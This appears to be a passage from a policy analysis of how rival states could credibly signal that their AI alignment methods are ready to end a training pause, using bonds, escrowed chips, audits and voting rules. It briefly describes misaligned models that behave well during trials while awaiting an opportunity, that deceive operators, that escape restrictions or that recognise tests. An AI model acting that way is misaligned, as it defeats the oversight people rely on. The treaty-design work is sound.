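An unready state might also have more to gain from a successful restart, for example if it had spent on capability what a ready state spent on alignment. If success were worth more than about 35 units to it, rather than 20, it would value resumption at more than 18 units and could outbid the ready state, so no sunk cost would separate the two.

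A smaller cost might be enough if the state committed in advance to a rule for sending costly signals. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) models a state that does this before it learns how resolved it is, for instance through a law or an automated system. The signal no longer has to be expensive enough to discourage imitators, so the state uses the smallest cost available. A state that incurs no cost can even look more resolved, the reverse of the usual meaning. A legislature could require its government to make a small public payment whenever its alignment methods failed a set test of readiness, and a rival could take the absence of a payment as a sign that the methods were ready. But the rival would need some way to check that the government was obeying the law.

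### Four ways of paying

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, classifies signals by when the sender pays and by whether the amount depends on what happens later.

| | Fixed amount | Amount depends on later events |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at the time of the signal | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| Paid later | Installment cost | Tying hands |

When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it would defend the host country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Leaders tie their hands when they make a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost, because a government pays for them in advance but loses less if it then fights. Such signals can be fairly modest. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, which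 Quek counts among the key reports Khrushchev received just before proposing a settlement.

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies this scheme to AI. It lists large investments in testing facilities as a sunk cost, tools that account for the use of AI chips as an installment cost, public commitments to test models as tying hands, and investments in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. These signals are meant to reveal intentions, and most would be weak evidence of readiness. An unready state has at least as much use for a testing facility as a ready one, so it would probably build one too.

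Quek also tested how people react to each kind of cost. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over territory. Each saw one kind of signal, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | Average rating, no cost | Average rating, low cost | Average rating, high cost |
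|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High costs made a threat more believable than no cost, although the increase for installment costs was not statistically significant. Low costs helped only when they were reducible. Comparisons between the rows are less reliable because the wording probably affected the answers. At zero cost, all four signals are the same empty threat, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. The steep rise for reducible costs may be partly due to their low rating at zero cost, since at high cost they did about as well as tying hands.

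The participants were also judging threats, where the question is whether a country means what it says. A rival judging a readiness claim must also decide whether the other government is right about its own models.

### Why sacrifice doesn't prove restraint

Patell and Guest (2026) model a closely related problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*. In their scenario, the United States is about to obtain AI powerful enough to threaten any rival's survival. It wants to convince its rivals that it wouldn't use the AI this way, so that they don't start a preventive war. The rivals don't know whether the United States is restrained or aggressive.

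Suppose, for illustration, that a preventive war would cost the United States 4 units, and that an aggressive United States would gain 10 by dominating its rival if the war were avoided. A restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 4 units to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would accept up to 14, because it would also gain the chance to dominate. The aggressive government would therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained one would, so sunk costs can't distinguish the two. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the state incurs them however it behaves.

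Patell and Guest find that tying hands and reducible costs can work even when they don't reveal which type of government is sending the signal. If the penalty for aggression is larger than the gain from it, both types send the signal and neither attacks, so the rival doesn't need to know which type it faces. The signals can also separate the two types, but only if an aggressive government would rather fight a preventive war than hold overwhelming power and leave it unused.

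Their result on sunk costs mostly doesn't apply to readiness claims. In their model the dangerous type gains more from being believed, but in the running example the ready state gains 18 units and the unready one gains 5. The result would apply if an unready state valued a restart more than a ready one did, which would happen if success were worth more than 35 units to the unready state. Their result on tying hands applies only partly. A large enough penalty can stop a government from acting aggressively, but it can't make a state's methods ready. At most, it could persuade a government whose rival had consented to a restart to wait until its own methods improved.

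Two general problems that Patell and Guest describe do apply here. One, which they call the *power shift* problem, is that a loss that looks large today may be trivial to a country that has acquired powerful AI. If the prize for a successful restart doubled to 40 units during a pause, an unready state would gain 22 units by resuming, up from 5. A loss of 10 units, set at the start, would no longer deter it.

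The other is the *type shift* problem. A restrained government can lose an election or become more aggressive as its power grows. Methods can also change type, because techniques that work on today's models may fail on the more capable ones that follow a restart. Suppose a state proves that its methods are ready now, with a 2% risk, but there is a chance $d$ that they will stop working, which would raise the risk to 15%. The rival then estimates the risk at $2\% + 13\% \times d$, and refuses if $d$ is above about 30%.

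They are more optimistic about cases where the rival is initially unsure of the danger, since a signal then only has to improve the rival's opinion somewhat. In the running example, the rival starts out thinking readiness is 60% likely and consents at about 70%, so a signal that some unready states also sent could still be enough to get its consent.

### Why it is harder to reassure than to threaten

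Yoder distinguishes signals of resolve, which a state uses to show a rival that it is willing to fight for something, from signals of reassurance, which it uses to show that the two sides' aims are compatible. A readiness claim is mostly an attempt to reassure, which Yoder argues is systematically harder than showing resolve.

Honest states often have to make sacrifices to reassure others. A leader who publicly vows to fight and means it never suffers the penalty for backing down. But a peaceful state that cuts its army to reassure a rival becomes more vulnerable to other countries, so it may decide not to make the cuts. If peaceful states send only weak signals, hostile ones can easily copy them. A ready state would face the same choice if the only convincing signal gave away valuable secrets.

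Public assurances, or promises of good behaviour, also seem to bind leaders less than public threats do. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country appeared to benefit. Yoder cites experiments in which the penalty for breaking an assurance was absent or weaker than the penalty for not carrying out a threat. But Patell and Guest cite an experiment by Takei which found that the penalty could make assurances credible, so the evidence is mixed.

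Rising states also find it harder to signal their intentions, because a hostile one has good reason to cooperate until it is stronger. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which worked with American-led institutions while American observers struggled to tell whether it did so because of its aims or its weakness. A laggard catching up during a pause would have the same trouble if it promised to consent once alignment was good enough, because it could raise new objections after closing the gap.

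Signals are also often ambiguous. A government might spend heavily on alignment because it takes the danger seriously, or because obedient models are more useful. Patell and Guest make a similar point about research on getting models to follow their specifications, which developers and governments want anyway. A rival can learn much only from spending that the state would not have made for other reasons.

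### A bond that the state would lose

A *forfeit bond* consists of assets that a state places beyond its control and loses if its readiness claim proves false. It resembles a reducible cost, because the state pays in advance and recovers its assets if all goes well. Suppose for now that a catastrophe is what proves the claim false, and that somebody can still collect the bond afterwards. An unready state then loses it 15% of the time and a ready state 2% of the time. A bond of $F$ units deters an unready state that would gain $V$ if

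$$0.15F > V$$

| | State that fears catastrophe | State that ignores catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from resuming if ready | 18 | 19.6 |
| Gain from resuming if unready | 5 | 17 |
| Sunk cost must exceed | 5 | 17 |
| Bond must exceed | 33 | 113 |
| Ready state's expected loss on that bond | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The bond has to be much larger than the sunk cost, but a ready state expects to lose very little of it. A bond just over 113 units would deter even an unready government that ignored catastrophe, and a ready one would still keep most of its gain. Finding the assets would be difficult, since 113 units is more than five times the prize for a successful restart.

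Both sides would also have to trust whoever held the bond. If the rival received the forfeited assets, it would have a reason to allege failures. Suppose a biased referee would confiscate the bond without cause in another 15% of cases. An unready state would then lose it 30% of the time and a ready one 17%. The bond could be smaller, at 17 units for a state that fears catastrophe, but the ready state's expected loss would rise from 0.7 units to 2.8. If wrongful confiscation were common enough, a bond would be little better than a sunk cost as a signal.

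### When nobody is left to collect

A catastrophe might destroy the institution that holds the bond, or leave a state so powerful that nobody could make it pay. Lawyers call a party *judgment-proof* if it couldn't pay what a court ordered. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) calls existential risk an extreme case, since few people, if any, could be held to account afterwards. If only one catastrophe in ten left anyone able to collect, the bonds in the table would have to be ten times as large, at about 333 and 1,133 units. If none did, no bond would be large enough to deter a state.

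The bond therefore has to depend on smaller failures that people survive. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) makes the same argument about developer liability in a commentary. If a system causes limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, courts should award punitive damages for the larger risk, because nobody could enforce a judgment after the catastrophe itself. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, similarly wants developers to be liable for events that "cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses".

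Suppose serious but survivable failures would follow 30% of unready restarts and 5% of ready ones. A bond of just over 17 units would then deter an unready state that feared catastrophe, and a bond of about 57 would deter an unready state that didn't. If such failures followed only 3% and 0.5% of restarts, the bonds would have to be about 167 and 567 units. A ready state's expected loss would be the same, but it would have to hand over assets worth 8 or 28 times the prize.

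Some dangers may give no warning, and a LawAI blog post concedes that near-miss liability has trouble with these. Penalties for small failures could also encourage developers to prevent those failures, which serve as warnings, without reducing the larger danger. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* accepts this objection and proposes that damages should depend heavily on how closely the harm is connected to the catastrophic risk. A bond could follow the same rule and be forfeited if, for example, a model deceived its operators or escaped its restrictions, but not if it gave a customer bad advice.

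The two states would have to define these events in advance, which insurers have not managed to do for AI. A *catastrophe bond* pays investors interest, but they lose their money if a specified disaster (the trigger) occurs. Insurers have long used such bonds for natural disasters, but according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), none exist for AI because nobody has found an acceptable trigger. For example, an outage at an AI company, or its withdrawal of a model, may have little to do with the losses an insurer has to cover.

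A bond also can't depend on the state reporting its own failures. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. This may be partly because the law was unclear about what companies had to report. A state with 113 units at stake would have much more reason to read the rules narrowly.

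Requiring states to pay in advance would avoid the problem of collecting the money later. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes a compulsory government scheme that charges each developer a fee based on its risk. Suppose a rival would lose 80 units in a catastrophe. If the fee equalled the rival's expected loss, a ready state would pay 1.6 units and an unready one 12. This would deter an unready state that feared catastrophe. But somebody would first have to estimate the risk, which is what the two states disagree about. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and use a scoring method meant to reward honest answers. Governments would probably put more pressure on such a survey than companies would.

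### States that are wrong about themselves

A government that wrongly believes its methods are ready expects a 2% risk, so it values resumption at 18 units, just as a ready state does. It will send any costly signal that a ready state would, including posting a bond. Costly signals can therefore deter liars but not mistaken governments. If more than about 64% of unready states are mistaken in this way, the rival will refuse however costly the signal is, even if every liar stays silent.

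A large bond can still help by giving a government a reason to check whether its methods are ready. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that they are. Without a bond, it would gain by resuming whether or not they were ready, so a test would not affect its decision and would be worth nothing to it. With a bond of 100 units that it forfeits in a catastrophe, resuming is worth 16 units if its methods are ready and −10 if they aren't. It would then pay up to 4 units for a perfect test, because the test would save it from an expected loss of 10 units in 40% of cases. A government that felt certain would still have no reason to test.

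Mistakes become more likely if a government listens to its most confident laboratory. If five laboratories have unready methods, and each has an independent 20% chance of believing its methods are ready, there is a 67% chance that at least one will believe it. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be one who has overestimated the prize's value. Trout hopes that compulsory insurance would reduce it, since the developer would have to persuade an insurer as well as itself.

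A signal can reveal an honest mistake only if sending it produces new evidence about the system. The signals a state might realistically send differ a lot in how much such evidence they produce.

### Using the system at home first

A state could put its AI systems in charge of its own power grid, hospitals or tax collection before asking its rival to accept any risk. Suppose a serious failure would do 40 units of damage to the country and would happen 30% of the time if its methods were unready. An unready state that feared catastrophe would expect to lose 12 units and gain 5 by bluffing, so it wouldn't try. One that ignored catastrophe would stand to gain 17, so it might go ahead.

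An overconfident state would also go ahead, but the trial might show that it was wrong. If ready systems never failed in such trials, a trial without failures would win the rival's consent as long as trials exposed at least 36% of unready states, the same figure as for a search that finds no failures. But the rival would have to be able to see any failures, which the state would prefer to hide.

The trial would test a model trained under the cap, so it would provide weaker evidence about the larger models that would follow a restart. A misaligned system waiting for a better opportunity would behave well throughout, and the trial would have put it in charge of the power grid. Governments also adopt AI because it saves money, so the rival would have to judge whether the state was taking more risk than it would have taken anyway. Limited trials in services that can run without AI would be safer,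 but an unready state would risk less by running them, so they would be less convincing.

### Paying rivals to find failures

A state could also offer a reward to anyone, including its rival's scientists, who found a serious failure in its models. If a discovery also blocks resumption, an unready state gains its 5 units only when the search fails. With a probability $f$ of discovery, a reward of $R$ units deters it if

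$$fR > 5(1-f)$$

Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator succeeded about 51% of the time with the easiest models and 22% with the hardest. At those rates, the reward would have to exceed about 4.8 units for the easiest models and 17.7 for the hardest. To deter a state that ignored catastrophe, it would have to exceed about 16 units for the easiest and 60 for the hardest.

A reward for proving the state's claim wrong is the most promising of these signals for catching honest mistakes. An overconfident state would gladly offer one, which would give outsiders a reason to look for errors. But even a huge reward shows little if outsiders don't have enough access to find anything, for example if they can only talk to the model for an hour.

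The reward probably matters more to independent researchers than to the rival government, which already has a reason to look for flaws if it wants the pause to continue. That government might also prefer to keep a flaw secret, because a flaw in a model that ran its opponent's infrastructure could be worth more as a weapon than as a reason to refuse consent. Close access would also expose secrets, as inspections do.

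### Publishing the methods

Publishing alignment methods is a poor costly signal because a ready state loses more by it than an unready one. Working methods are worth more to a competitor than methods that fail. Suppose a ready state gives up secrets worth 6 units by publishing, while an unready one gives up only 1. If their rival took publication as proof of readiness, the ready state would gain 12 units overall and the unready state 4, so both would publish.

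Publishing alignment methods is useful because others can test them. An overconfident state would publish too, and outsiders might discover its mistake by trying the method on their own models. During a pause, they could do this only on models below the cap, so they still wouldn't know whether the method would keep working on more capable ones.

Publication also can't be reversed if the rival remains unconvinced. CSET notes that costly signals involve tensions between transparency and security, and suggests that governments consider how and through which channels to reveal a capability, as well as whether to reveal it at all. A state might start by publishing a method it no longer depends on. It would give up less that way, but the rival would also learn less about the methods behind the readiness claim.

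### Chips in escrow

Patell and Guest suggest a form of escrow in which the United States could house many AI chips in a jurisdiction over which it has little control and keep using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its commitment. A state could back a readiness claim in the same way, by placing chips that it would forfeit if the claim proved false.

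Chips have several advantages over money. The state can still use chips while they are in escrow, so they can stay there indefinitely, and there need not be a date after which the state can misbehave without forfeiting them. Computing power is also likely to remain valuable as AI becomes more capable. (Patell and Guest also suggest prized historical artefacts, which powerful AI would not make more abundant, or an escrow that grows with the economy.) If the failed system ran on the forfeited chips, destroying them might also limit the damage.

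But the chips would have to be worth more than 33 or 113 units, while success is worth only 20. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would keep every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in monitored facilities, but each country would secure the chips within its own borders. An escrow would require governments to send a large share of them abroad. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today. They also warn that an aggressive state with powerful AI might take its assets back by force. That would be harder if the host could destroy the chips quickly.

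An overconfident state would be as willing to put its chips in escrow as a ready one. Other states would learn nothing about its methods from the escrow until something went wrong, unless the risk of losing the chips led it to test those methods more carefully first.

### Accepting liability

A state could promise to compensate its rival and other countries for any harm its AI systems caused. If enforced, this promise would work like a bond, since an unready state would expect to pay more often. But no court could easily make a nuclear power pay, and a government might deny responsibility. The promise is therefore credible only if a third party already holds the money in escrow.

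The rival would also have to prove that the state's system caused the harm. Strict liability would help, because a victim doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Trout recommends it for frontier developers, along with a limit on what they owe, as in nuclear power. A limit makes insurance easier to arrange, but it also works like a small bond. If a state had to pay at most 20 units after a failure that happened 15% of the time, it would expect to lose at most 3, too little to deter even an unready state that feared catastrophe.

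An overconfident government would readily accept liability because it would expect never to pay. Requiring insurance offers some protection against this, since an insurer with its own money at risk may be less optimistic. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a member-owned insurer that it describes as critical to the nuclear industry's effective self-regulation. The paper also reports a suggestion that catastrophe bonds could reveal what investors privately know about extreme risks from AI. A rival might take a low price for insuring a restart as a sign of readiness.

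The price would be informative only if insurers and investors could judge the risk for themselves. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that AI companies know far more about this risk than the rest of the market. An insurer that relied on an overconfident laboratory for information would probably set the price too low.

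## Which commitments and decision rules would weaken the incentive to misstate?

How much a state can gain by lying about alignment progress depends on how the states decide whether to end the pause. The drafters of a pause agreement can influence that decision in advance by choosing what a state must show, who judges whether it has done so, and what happens if the judges or the states disagree.

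### What each condition would tempt states to do

Finke judges resumption conditions by four criteria. A condition is accurate if states can meet it only when the risk has fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it. It is verifiable if everyone can tell whether a state has met it. It preserves sovereignty if a state keeps a plausible way out, since a state that feels trapped is more likely to break the agreement. It has precedent if something like it has worked in earlier treaties.

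Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He assumes governments expect large economic benefits from AI and fear it about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If governments are expected to lie, verifiability should probably rank higher than he puts it, because an accurate condition that nobody can check leaves the most room for misstatement.

The table shows Finke's grades on the three criteria he ranks highest. The last column applies the payoff rule to each condition.

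| Condition for resuming | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Main temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all states must consent) | Medium | Low | High | Eager state overstates progress |
| Fixed date | Low | Medium | High | Both sides misstate progress before a vote on renewal |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | State that wants to leave exaggerates an outside threat |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Eager state hides incidents, reluctant state exaggerates or causes them |
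| Global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Reluctant state refuses to join |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Eager state overstates progress, reluctant state disputes it |
| Conditions set later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Each state argues for the tests that suit it |

("Preparedness" is Finke's term for alignment research together with society's ability to cope with AI.)

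A fixed date leaves states the least to lie about, but it doesn't measure alignment. Progress in preparedness is the most accurate condition, but states would also have the most reason to misreport it.

A condition based on incidents is less objective than it looks. One database that Finke cites attributed 211 of the 370 AI incidents it counted in 2025 to malicious actors, so criminals could prolong the pause without meaning to. A government reluctant to end the pause could prolong it deliberately by secretly causing incidents. Finke also points out that a good safety record under a cap is weak evidence that training without one would be safe.

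The results of preparedness tests depend heavily on small details. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours in total without any of them getting it to produce harmful output on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. An eager state would want the test to end after the 3,000 hours, while its rival would want to include the public challenge.

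### A fixed period, then agreed conditions

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for resumption covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. The states would have to agree to these conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He bases this on the 1985 Vienna Convention, which committed states to research on the ozone layer and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Unlike the Vienna Convention, his agreement would impose limits from the start and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them.

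Much depends on what happens if the states can't agree on conditions. Finke says that the agreement should end after five years, which suggests that it would lapse. If so, an eager state could reject every proposed condition and wait. In the running example, where readiness is 60% likely and the average risk is 7.2%, the eager state would gain 12.8 units from a lapse and its rival would lose 1.1, so the rival might accept very weak conditions to avoid one. If the pause continued by default, the reluctant state could reject every condition instead. A default between these extremes, such as a small fixed increase in the cap, would leave each side with less to gain from blocking an agreement.

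Finke would also let a state withdraw at four months' notice because of extraordinary events, such as a state outside the agreement obtaining enough chips to catch up. Companies have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, so the signatories would have roughly enough time to respond. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Scher and colleagues want 12 months' notice and would allow sabotage or even military attack against a state that withdrew and then moved towards superintelligence.

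If leaving the pause is easy, a state eager to resume development has less reason to lie about alignment, since it can leave without persuading anyone. Easy exit also weakens its rival's power to veto resumption. Making exit harder protects the pause but makes a false claim of readiness more valuable.

### Vetoes, majorities and expert councils

Suppose five states have consent thresholds of 3%, 5.9%, 10%, 15% and 20%, and all know the true risk. If each has a veto, training resumes only when the risk is below 3%, the most cautious state's threshold. If a majority decides, training resumes when the risk is below 10%, the middle threshold.

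States can also misjudge the risk. Suppose each state independently has an 80% chance of judging correctly whether the methods are ready, and votes according to its judgment except as noted in the table.

| Rule | Ready methods refused | Unready methods approved |
|---|---|---|
| Every state has a veto | 67% | 0.03% |
| Every state has a veto, one always refuses | 100% | 0% |
| Majority | 6% | 6% |
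| Majority, one always refuses | 18% | 3% |
| Majority, two always approve | 1% | 49% |

A veto almost rules out resuming too early, but it makes resuming too late likely and lets one determined state prolong the pause forever. A majority vote balances the two errors if the voters are honest. But if two of five states are committed to resuming, a mistake by just one of the other three is enough to end the pause too early.

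The result also depends on how many times the states vote. If they vote ten times and their errors are independent each time, honest states with vetoes will approve ready methods at least once in 98% of cases. A majority will approve unready methods at least once in 45% of cases. A majority rule therefore needs a limit on how often a state can request another vote.

A veto may offer less protection in practice than these figures suggest. A state's vote changes the outcome only if the other four have all approved. If those four voted honestly, a state with doubts should conclude that the methods are about 99% likely to be ready, and approve. But if every state reasons this way, their approvals are very weak evidence that the methods are ready.

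The voting rule also affects which states have a reason to lie. When every state has a veto, the eager state needs to convince the most cautious one, which can refuse without giving a false reason. When a majority decides, both sides need to win over undecided states, so both have a reason to misstate the evidence. Scher and colleagues would start with a council of the United States and China that acts only by consensus, whereas the companion treaty to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on majority votes.

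States could reduce the scope for disagreement by deciding how much risk is acceptable when they sign the agreement and having an expert council estimate the risk later. A vote would combine these two questions. Finke warns that this might not satisfy governments, which could be more or less cautious than the council or care about different dangers, such as mass unemployment. He suggests asking the experts narrower questions instead, such as whether researchers have solved a published list of problems.

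A council isn't automatically more accurate than a vote, because members who all rely on the same flawed test will be wrong together. In the example, five experts who always make the same mistakes would approve unready methods 20% of the time, the same as a single expert. Governments could also fill the council with sympathetic experts.

### Who appoints and pays the auditors

In Gujarat, India, many heavily polluting factories must have a private auditor measure their emissions. Normally, the factory chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative with 473 factories.

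The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants, assigned each an auditor, and paid the auditors from a central pool. An independent team made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

When plants hired their own auditors, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. The result held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditors working under both systems, so it probably didn't come from hiring more honest people. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

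A longer report on the experiment, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), helps explain the false readings. Plants that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000, so many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements. Under the new system, auditors received 45,000 rupees in the first year and between 35,000 and 52,500 in the second, depending on their accuracy.

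The false readings also clustered just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of the ordinary audits reported a level in that range, but only 19% of the independent readings at those plants fell there. Under the new system the figures were 39% and 14%, so auditors still reported some falsely low readings. In a pause, test scores clustered just above the pass mark would be a similar warning sign.

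Increasing inspections alone was less effective. In another part of the experiment, Duflo and colleagues increased government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors reported more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The researchers think too many steps separated inspections from penalties. Inspectors in a pause might have the same problem if their findings had no definite effect on the cap.

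Two states could copy much of the Gujarat system. They could pay auditors from a joint fund, draw them at random from a list that both had approved, and have another team repeat one audit in five. To measure the auditors' accuracy, they could include models with planted flaws among those under review. Suppose these measures cut the share of unready states that pass from 60% to 12%, the same proportional fall as in Gujarat, while 80% of ready states still passed. After a pass, the rival would then estimate the risk at 3.2% instead of 6.3%, and would consent.

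The real effect could be much smaller. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they couldn't measure how much each one helped. Gujarat also had a regulator with authority over the plants, and the second team could measure the pollution directly. A dispute between Washington and Beijing over alignment would have neither, and auditors might care more about their own country than about their fees.

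A study of air pollution in China gives some idea of what happens when officials lose control of the measurements. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported levels of PM10, a common measure of particles in the air, just before and just after cities automated their monitoring. Across 654 comparisons, reported levels immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the air didn't change, the earlier reports were about 26% too low.

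Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the result. They found no corresponding jump across the full sample in aerosol optical depth, a separate measure of particles in the air, which suggests that only the reports had changed. In a working-paper version of the study, Greenstone and colleagues report that more polluted cities had understated their pollution more, and that poorer cities had too.

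During a pause, automated systems could log how much computation each chip cluster performs and send inspectors a record of every alignment test, so that a laboratory couldn't quietly discard bad results. But no instrument can measure alignment itself, and people can interfere with instruments. In 2016, the authorities caught officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffing cotton gauze into air monitors. A laboratory could similarly distort an automated test by coaching its models beforehand.

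### Fixing the standard early

States find it easier to agree on a fair standard before they know who will benefit from it. Suppose that when they sign the agreement, each state in the running example thinks it equally likely to end up as the eager state, which gains 20 units from a successful restart, or the reluctant one, which gains 5. Both expect an average gain of 12.5 units, against a loss of 80 in a catastrophe, so both would accept a risk of up to

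$$\frac{12.5}{12.5+80} \approx 13.5\%$$

Once the two states know their positions, one will want a limit of 20% and the other 5.9%. Each will then have a reason to misstate the evidence to get around the agreed limit.

Washington and Beijing would have some idea of their relative positions. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. But neither government knows which country will find alignment methods that work, or how the pause will change the gap.

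Finke's plan to set conditions later has a drawback. After five years, scientists will know more about alignment, but governments will also know more about which tests favour them. The states could avoid some of this problem by agreeing at the start on the acceptable level of risk, who the judges will be and what error rates a test may have, and leaving the choice of tests until later.

A standard set early helps only if the states expect it to last. Suppose the eager state would have to spend 10 units to make its methods ready, and a successful claim would then be worth 18. If the chance that its rival will raise the standard afterwards is more than about 44%, the work isn't worth doing. The state may instead spend less and try to look ready. American officials created a similar problem when they suggested that sanctions on Iraq might remain even if it disarmed.

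The standard should sometimes rise, for instance if researchers discover that models can recognise a test. Banning changes to the standard would protect the eager state from unfair demands but might commit everyone to a useless test. The agreement could instead require whoever wants a stricter standard to show that a model with a known flaw passes the existing one. Any stricter standard should apply to both states.

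Scher and colleagues propose an emergency rule for the training cap that could also work here. The head of their technical body could change the cap immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the council approved it. Under a similar rule, a temporary increase in the standard would give experts time to examine a newly discovered flaw, but a reluctant state could not make the increase permanent without its rival's consent.

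### Increases that expire

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had an unusual rule known as *snapback*. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United Nations lifted sanctions. If a participant reported serious violations, the sanctions would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, but one that wanted to protect Iran couldn't use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

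An AI agreement could make each increase in the cap expire after, say, six months unless both states voted to keep it. A reluctant state would risk less by agreeing to an increase it could later reverse alone, so it would have less reason to dispute the initial claim of alignment progress.

Suppose the first step of a restart carries a fifth of the total risk and brings a fifth of the benefit. Suppose also that, if the methods are unready, there is a 50% chance that warning signs appear during this step and the states reverse it. The total risk of an unready restart then falls from 15% to 9%, and the average risk from 7.2% to 4.8%. The reluctant state, which would otherwise refuse, would gain slightly by agreeing. It would still refuse if the chance of warning signs and reversal were below about 44%.

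The eager state would still prefer to continue after a warning, since even an unready restart is worth 5 units to it. It would have a reason to hide warnings or explain them away. Reversal therefore has to depend on its rival's vote or on an event that inspectors can observe directly.

The Iran agreement also shows how a reversal can fail to settle a dispute. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, but Iran, Russia and China rejected this as invalid. Finke's pessimistic case similarly assumes that signatories could not physically stop one another's AI development. Scher and colleagues mention technical options, including chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing their licences. With such chips, a vote to end a cap increase could take effect even if the other government objected. The states would also need to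 agree in advance to lock away or delete models trained under the higher cap.

### Resuming together

A reluctant state may oppose resumption mainly because it fears its rival would get ahead. Raising the cap for both states at the same time reduces that fear, but then both need methods that work. Suppose each state's training carries an independent risk of 2% if its methods are ready and 15% if they are not. If both are ready, the combined risk is about 4%, and both consent. If only one is ready, the combined risk is 16.7%, which only the eager state would accept.

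A reluctant state could then prolong the pause by pretending its own methods were not ready. The eager state would have a reason to exaggerate its rival's progress as well as its own. One answer is for the ready state to share its methods, although it would lose valuable secrets. Another is to let only the ready state resume, which would bring back the fear of falling behind.

Joint approval of individual training runs might discourage unreasonable refusals. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve every run large enough to require monitoring, wherever it took place. A government that blocked its rival's runs without good reason could expect the same treatment, though this would not deter a state that was content for all training to stop.

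### Making failed objections costly

An agreement can also make it expensive to raise bad objections. Suppose a state would lose 5 units from a safe restart and therefore wants to block it. It objects without evidence, and a panel mistakenly upholds such objections 20% of the time. If the state pays a penalty of $F$ units whenever the panel rejects its objection, it will stay silent when

$$0.8F > 0.2 \times 5$$

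so any penalty above 1.25 units is enough.

A larger penalty could deter states from raising honest doubts. The reluctant state in the running example would gain from a ready restart and lose from an unready one. It thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival's methods are unready, and if they were, the panel would uphold its objection 80% of the time. It will object only if the penalty is below about 2.3 units. The right penalty is therefore in a fairly narrow range, and the drafters wouldn't know the numbers needed to calculate it.

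The Chemical Weapons Convention is a milder model. Any member can demand an inspection of another member's sites at short notice, but three quarters of the treaty's executive council can stop a frivolous request. The council can also consider whether a state that abused the right should pay some of the cost. No state requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well these limits would work in a serious dispute. The limits may also have discouraged reasonable requests.

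Instead of a fine, each state could have a limited number of objections and get back any that the panel upheld. A state that expected many increases in the cap would save its objections for serious flaws. Before the final increase it would have no reason to save any, so it would probably use whatever it had left.

Deadlines would prevent some delay without punishing anyone. Scher and colleagues' dispute rules require a state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A similar rule could dismiss an objection unless the objecting state produced, within a set time, a failure that others could reproduce. The time limit should start only once that state has full access to the model. Otherwise, a state eager to end the pause could defeat objections by withholding access.

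### Sharing the benefits

The reluctant state's threshold is low because it has little to gain. Its rival could increase that gain by promising a share of the benefits, such as new medicines or access to the resulting AI systems. If the gain rose from 5 units to 15, the reluctant state's threshold would rise from 5.9% to $15/95$, or 15.8%. The effect on the eager state's threshold depends on whether sharing reduces its own gain.

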